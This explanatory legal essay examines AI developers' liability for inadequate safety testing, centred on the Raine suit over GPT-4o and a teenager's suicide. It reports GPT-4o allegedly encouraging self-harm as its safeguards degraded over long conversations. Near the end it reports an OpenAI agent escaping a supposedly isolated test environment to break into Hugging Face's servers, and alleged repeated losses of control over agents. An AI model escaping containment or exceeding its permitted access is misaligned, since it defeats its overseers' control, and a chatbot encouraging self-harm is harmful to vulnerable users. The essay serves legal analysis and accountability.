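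New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must publish transparency reports on these models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

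These statutes will not help most people injured by a chatbot. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. California's law also concerns catastrophes. A court could therefore find that neither legislature was trying to prevent a harmful conversation with one user. A published framework may be more useful to a plaintiff than the statute that requires it, because a developer that promised a test and then skipped it would struggle to call the test unreasonable.

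Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating their models for systemic risks and, with some exceptions, to using independent outside evaluators. American courts need not follow European rules, but a developer that already runs a test to comply with them would have difficulty convincing a California jury that the test was impractical.

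Congress may change the American rules. In September 2026, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a more direct approach for the states in its model bill of July 2026, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill has no legal force unless a state legislature enacts it. It would define the most capable models as products and require courts to consider pre-deployment testing when they decide whether a model is defective. The testing would have to be reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Courts would consider whether red-teamers had enough expertise, time and access, whether the developer tested its controls in realistic conditions, and whether it retested after significant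 changes. The bill covers severe psychological harm as well as physical injury, so it is much more relevant to chatbot cases than SB 53. A developer could not defeat a claim just by complying with regulations or industry practice.

The bill would make poor testing count towards a finding that a model is defective, but it would not create a separate claim for failure to test. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the defective model caused the harm. Developers would have to keep their test results and related records for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference on the factors those records concern. The inference would help to prove that the testing was inadequate, but it would not necessarily establish what a better test would have found.

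### Misbehaviour as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes a way around much of this difficulty. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide or agreeing with a psychotic user's delusions, he thinks the injured person should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the injured person but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

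Courts already allow similar inferences. Under the negligence doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer carelessness from a kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Many states also let a product's clear malfunction serve as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to adopt a similar malfunction rule for AI models, because product liability covers only products a company sells or distributes and so may not cover a model a developer uses internally. He suggests courts could recognise a malfunction when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety.

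Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a plaintiff who claims that tests were missing would not have to begin by identifying the test that a reasonable developer would have run and proving what it would have found. Ramakrishnan reasons that serious misbehaviour by a model strongly suggests that the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have detected the tendency or knew about it and released the model anyway. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model's behaviour caused her injury. Ramakrishnan expects that many such plaintiffs could eventually find evidence of carelessness without the rule, but the rule would save them money and strengthen their position in settlement talks.

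The inference is weaker for rare failures. A model that holds millions of conversations may occasionally say something terrible even after excellent testing, and one transcript does not show how often that happens. The milder version of the proposal handles this better, because the developer could show the jury its testing records and argue that it had been careful. In California, the supreme court's doubts in *Gilead* could also hinder a plaintiff who relied on negligence without claiming a defect.

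### Outside evaluators

Developers often let outside organisations test their models before release, and an injured user might also want to sue the tester. The closest California precedent again concerns breast implants. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, Dow Chemical studied whether silicones were toxic. Much of the work was for Dow Corning, which it half owned and which began marketing silicone implants in 1964. Women who sued over the implants alleged that Dow Chemical had been careless in doing or reporting the research. Dow Chemical conceded, for example, that the printed report of a 1957 rat study left out its researchers' observation that globules in the animals' livers might be silicone rather than fat.

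Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who provides a service to another, such as a tester working for a manufacturer, can owe a duty of care to third parties if he should recognise that the service is necessary for their protection. The plaintiff must also show either that the tester's carelessness increased the risk, that the tester had taken over a duty the manufacturer owed her, or that she or the manufacturer relied on the work.

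In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), Justice Kathryn Werdegar held for the California Supreme Court that Dow Chemical owed no duty to the women who sued over their silicone implants. The women relied mainly on research done before the first implant operation in 1962. Dow Chemical never tested the implants themselves, and Dow Corning's medical division later had its own scientists. The court reasoned that, when Dow Chemical did the research, harm to these patients was too remote for the company to have seen its work as necessary for their protection. Justice Mosk dissented and would have sent the case to trial. He pointed out that Dow Chemical's scientists had listed hazards of silicones as early as 1948, and that doctors were already putting other silicone implants into patients in the 1950s.

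Most of Werdegar's reasons would not protect an organisation that tests a finished AI model a few weeks before its release, because the evaluator examines the actual product and knows the public is about to use it. But a tester is responsible only for the task it took on. If a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the evaluator has not undertaken to check how the model treats a suicidal user. An evaluator that reports a danger accurately has done its job, even if the developer ignores the report.

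Plaintiffs may need evaluators more as witnesses than as defendants, but Ramakrishnan doubts that evaluators will be easy to recruit. Many of the leading evaluation organisations have founders and staff who used to work for the large developers, and some of these people probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily. Shanklin reported in *New York Will Independently Test AI Models* (2026) that New York plans to have a state research centre test models itself. These tests could provide more independent evidence.

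A developer that hires a competent evaluator and acts on its findings will have better evidence of reasonable care. But it cannot transfer its own duty to the evaluator, just as Buick could not leave the safety of its wheels to the supplier.

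## The claim that GPT-4o was not tested enough

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months, and his parents allege that the chatbot, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, encouraged and helped him.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They amended their complaint on 22 October, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

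The parents complain at length about OpenAI's testing, but none of their seven claims is for negligent testing. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each in both strict liability and negligence. It also pleads unfair competition, wrongful death and a claim for the harm Adam suffered before he died. After *Valentine*, a careful California lawyer would plead the case this way.

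### One week of testing

According to the parents, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

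OpenAI told the Washington Post in July 2024 that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Other plaintiffs have since repeated the allegation in nearly the same words, for example in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but this adds no evidence for it. OpenAI's internal schedules should show how long the testing took, if the parents' lawyers obtain them.

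Even if the parents prove the one-week figure, it may not help them much. They say OpenAI's preparedness team described the testing as "squeezed", but by their own account that team evaluates catastrophic risks. Longer tests for those risks would have revealed little about how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager. The parents therefore need evidence about the tests for self-harm.

### The two scores

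The parents take that evidence from the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing and known risks. The parents say GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, which score a model's answer to one message, but 73.5 per cent in multi-turn tests, which score its behaviour over several exchanges. They argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but checked its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts.

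Both figures are genuine. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before the GPT-5 card, gives the same scores for GPT-4o beside those of other OpenAI models:

| Answers not judged unsafe | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, self-harm intent and instructions combined | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Newer test, self-harm intent | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
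| Newer test, self-harm instructions | 73.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

The two tests differed in difficulty as well as in the number of turns. OpenAI explained that its recent models scored so highly on the older set that it no longer gave a useful signal, so it made the new set harder, with less straightforward requests and conversations closer to those of real users. Some of the fall from 100 to 73.5 per cent may therefore come from harder requests, and the scores don't show how much comes from length. An expert could find out by putting the same request to the model at the start of a conversation and again after many messages. OpenAI called the newer set "highly multi-turn" but did not describe the older one as single-prompt, which is the parents' reasonable inference.

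The parents also misdescribe the 73.5 per cent figure as a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions. OpenAI had other models grade GPT-4o's answers, and the figure is the share that the graders did not find unsafe under OpenAI's policies. So GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer in just over a quarter of a set of difficult conversations, but this does not mean that it failed a quarter of the suicidal people who used it. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI cautioned that error rates on its benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic".

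A real conversation can also be harder for a model to handle than a test. Adam's parents allege that by April 2025, after seven months of regular use, he was having more than 300 chats a day. A short scripted exchange does not reproduce that kind of use. In 2026 OpenAI reported differences between the results of its offline tests of GPT-5.3 Instant and its trials with live users, and said it would investigate them.

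The score may not be for the version of GPT-4o that Adam used, because OpenAI updated the model several times after launch. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.4 card that its scores for older models come from their latest versions. If it did the same in August 2025, the 73.5 per cent is for GPT-4o as it was months after Adam died.

Still, the parents can point out that o4-mini scored 90.1 per cent on the same conversations, so the difficulty of the test does not fully explain GPT-4o's score. They could argue from this that a safer model was possible. OpenAI could reply that o4-mini is a different kind of model, which reasons at length before it answers, and that it was released only after Adam's death.

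### Whether a chatbot is a product

The strict liability claims require a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government reported.

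Conway ruled before either side had presented evidence, and her decision does not bind a California court. Her distinction is also hard to apply. Safeguards that weaken during a long conversation look like a software defect, but users encounter that defect only through what the model writes. OpenAI can argue that the parents object to what ChatGPT wrote, and the parents can answer that a safety mechanism stopped working. Test results help the parents because they describe how the model behaves across many conversations, rather than what it wrote in one.

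A negligence claim does not strictly require a product, but after *Gilead* a California court may still expect proof of a defect. The Raines have largely avoided this problem by alleging a defect in their negligence claims too.

### What OpenAI could have known in May 2024

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post that they now quote against it. The company wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The parents allege that OpenAI discovered the problem either during the shortened testing or in the following months. If it learned later, they can argue that it should have warned users before April 2025, without having to prove that a test was missing.

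There were earlier signs of the general danger. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five exchanges per session because long conversations had produced strange and hostile replies. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting an emotional bond with the model, and called for more study of such effects over longer periods. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had published instructions for its models to let people with mental health problems "feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources and not quit the conversation. OpenAI must therefore have expected some users to talk to its chatbot at length about their distress.

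This would probably be enough to require a test under Judge Donald's approach in *Krumpelbeck*, which asked about the general kind of harm. Under Judge Sutton's narrower approach in *Rodriguez*, OpenAI could argue that nobody had yet shown that self-harm safeguards in particular weaken as a conversation gets longer.

A multi-turn test was almost certainly feasible. The GPT-4o card describes outside red-teamers holding multi-turn conversations with the model between March and June 2024. This also weakens the parents' allegation that OpenAI relied almost entirely on isolated prompts, although much of the red-teaming concerned the model's new voice features. The card doesn't show how GPT-4o handled a long conversation about suicide. By 2026 OpenAI was running pre-release tests that simulated extended conversations about mental health and self-harm. Experts would probably disagree about how well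 it could have automated such tests two years earlier, but a few people could have typed the messages by hand. Under Hand's comparison of cost and risk, that burden is small relative to the risk of a death.

In April 2025 Altman defended early release more broadly, arguing that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. In October 2026 he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology, as Opsahl reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). This argument is fair for faults that appear only when millions of people use a model. It is much weaker for dangers that a developer could have simulated before release, because users then bear the risk of a test that the developer could have run without them.

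### Whether a better test would have prevented the death

Even if OpenAI had run a multi-turn test in May 2024 and GPT-4o had scored badly, the parents would still have to prove that OpenAI would have changed the model or warned users. They would also have to prove that the change or warning would have prevented Adam's death.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's later conduct. For its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI ran new tests on the August release of GPT-5, which scored 50.7 per cent on emotional reliance and 27.3 per cent on mental health. The version of 3 October scored 97.6 and 92.6 per cent. So OpenAI could improve these scores greatly within about seven weeks, though the score on self-harm instructions rose only from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent. But a bad result does not always stop a release. OpenAI reported in the card for GPT-5.1 that one version had become worse at handling self-harm prompts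 with images, and that it was still working on improvements.

The parents' account of a rushed launch could complicate their case. If Altman was as determined to beat Google as they allege, a bad test score might not have delayed the launch. But OpenAI can hardly make that argument to a jury, since that would mean saying it would have ignored evidence of danger to suicidal users.

It is even harder to show that a better test would have prevented Adam's death. The parents allege that until May 2024 OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm, and that it deliberately dropped the rule. They say it loosened the rules again in February 2025, when it moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. OpenAI already knew what instructions it had written, so if they caused the behaviour, a better test would have mattered only if the results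 had persuaded OpenAI to reverse them. Eleven months passed between the launch and Adam's death, which gave OpenAI many later chances to find the problem. Those chances strengthen the claim about warnings but make the single week in May 2024 less important.

OpenAI denied responsibility in the answer it filed in November 2025. It blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that required users under eighteen to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm. It also pointed to other causes, saying Adam's chats showed that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

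The misuse defence looks weak if OpenAI should have expected the use, and its published instructions on mental health suggest that it did. The evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is a more serious problem for the parents because it makes it harder to show that a safer chatbot would have saved him. It does not defeat the claim by itself, since in California a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm. The parents can use the 100 referrals to support their claim, because they fit a failure described in OpenAI's blog post, in which the chatbot first directs a user to a suicide hotline but, after many more messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

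OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Adam wrote the prompts, but GPT-4o composed the replies, so OpenAI has to argue that its own model's output counts as somebody else's information. The law's wording makes this difficult. The argument fits a claim about testing especially badly, because such a claim concerns what OpenAI did before Adam typed anything.

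OpenAI has used a different defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be less convincing in *Raine*, where the parents allege that Adam repeatedly told the chatbot about his intentions.

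### The pending suits

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately. California has combined many of the ChatGPT lawsuits into a single proceeding, JCCP 5431. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expect them to be added to that proceeding, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

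On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. Florida had filed the first such suit in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next without enough safety testing, but their main accusation is that it misled the public. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises their theory as being that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The states want penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

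A state suing under consumer protection law avoids much of the difficulty that the Raines face. It generally has to prove that the company made misleading claims about safety. It does not have to prove what a missing test would have found, or that the test would have saved anyone. A court could therefore decide these cases without saying how much testing is enough.

Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Iowa then led fifteen states in demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The question here is whether OpenAI took enough care while testing, because the test itself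 caused the harm, whereas the cases about cars and drugs concerned companies that tested too little.

California sued OpenAI over the same incident, the Hugging Face hack, on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

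### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan objects that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. *Raine* illustrates the problem. OpenAI built a harder test, ran its older model through it and published the poor result, which the parents then used to attack the earlier testing. They treated the blog post about long conversations as an admission too. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to leave its older models out of published comparisons, although these help people choose between models.

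Bonta's suit suggests the problem extends to regulators. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI may have been protecting itself from this kind of lawsuit.

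The rule on constructive knowledge is a partial answer, because a developer that avoids a reasonable test cannot plead ignorance. But someone still has to prove what the test would have revealed, which is much easier when the developer has published the scores. The rule also gives developers no reason to publish their results. A developer that tests thoroughly and keeps the results private may be in a better position than OpenAI was, at least until a court orders it to disclose them.

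Outside oversight before release would address this more directly. If an independent body chose the tests and received the results, a developer could not protect itself by failing to look for dangers. The body would still have to test for the right danger, not only for catastrophes.
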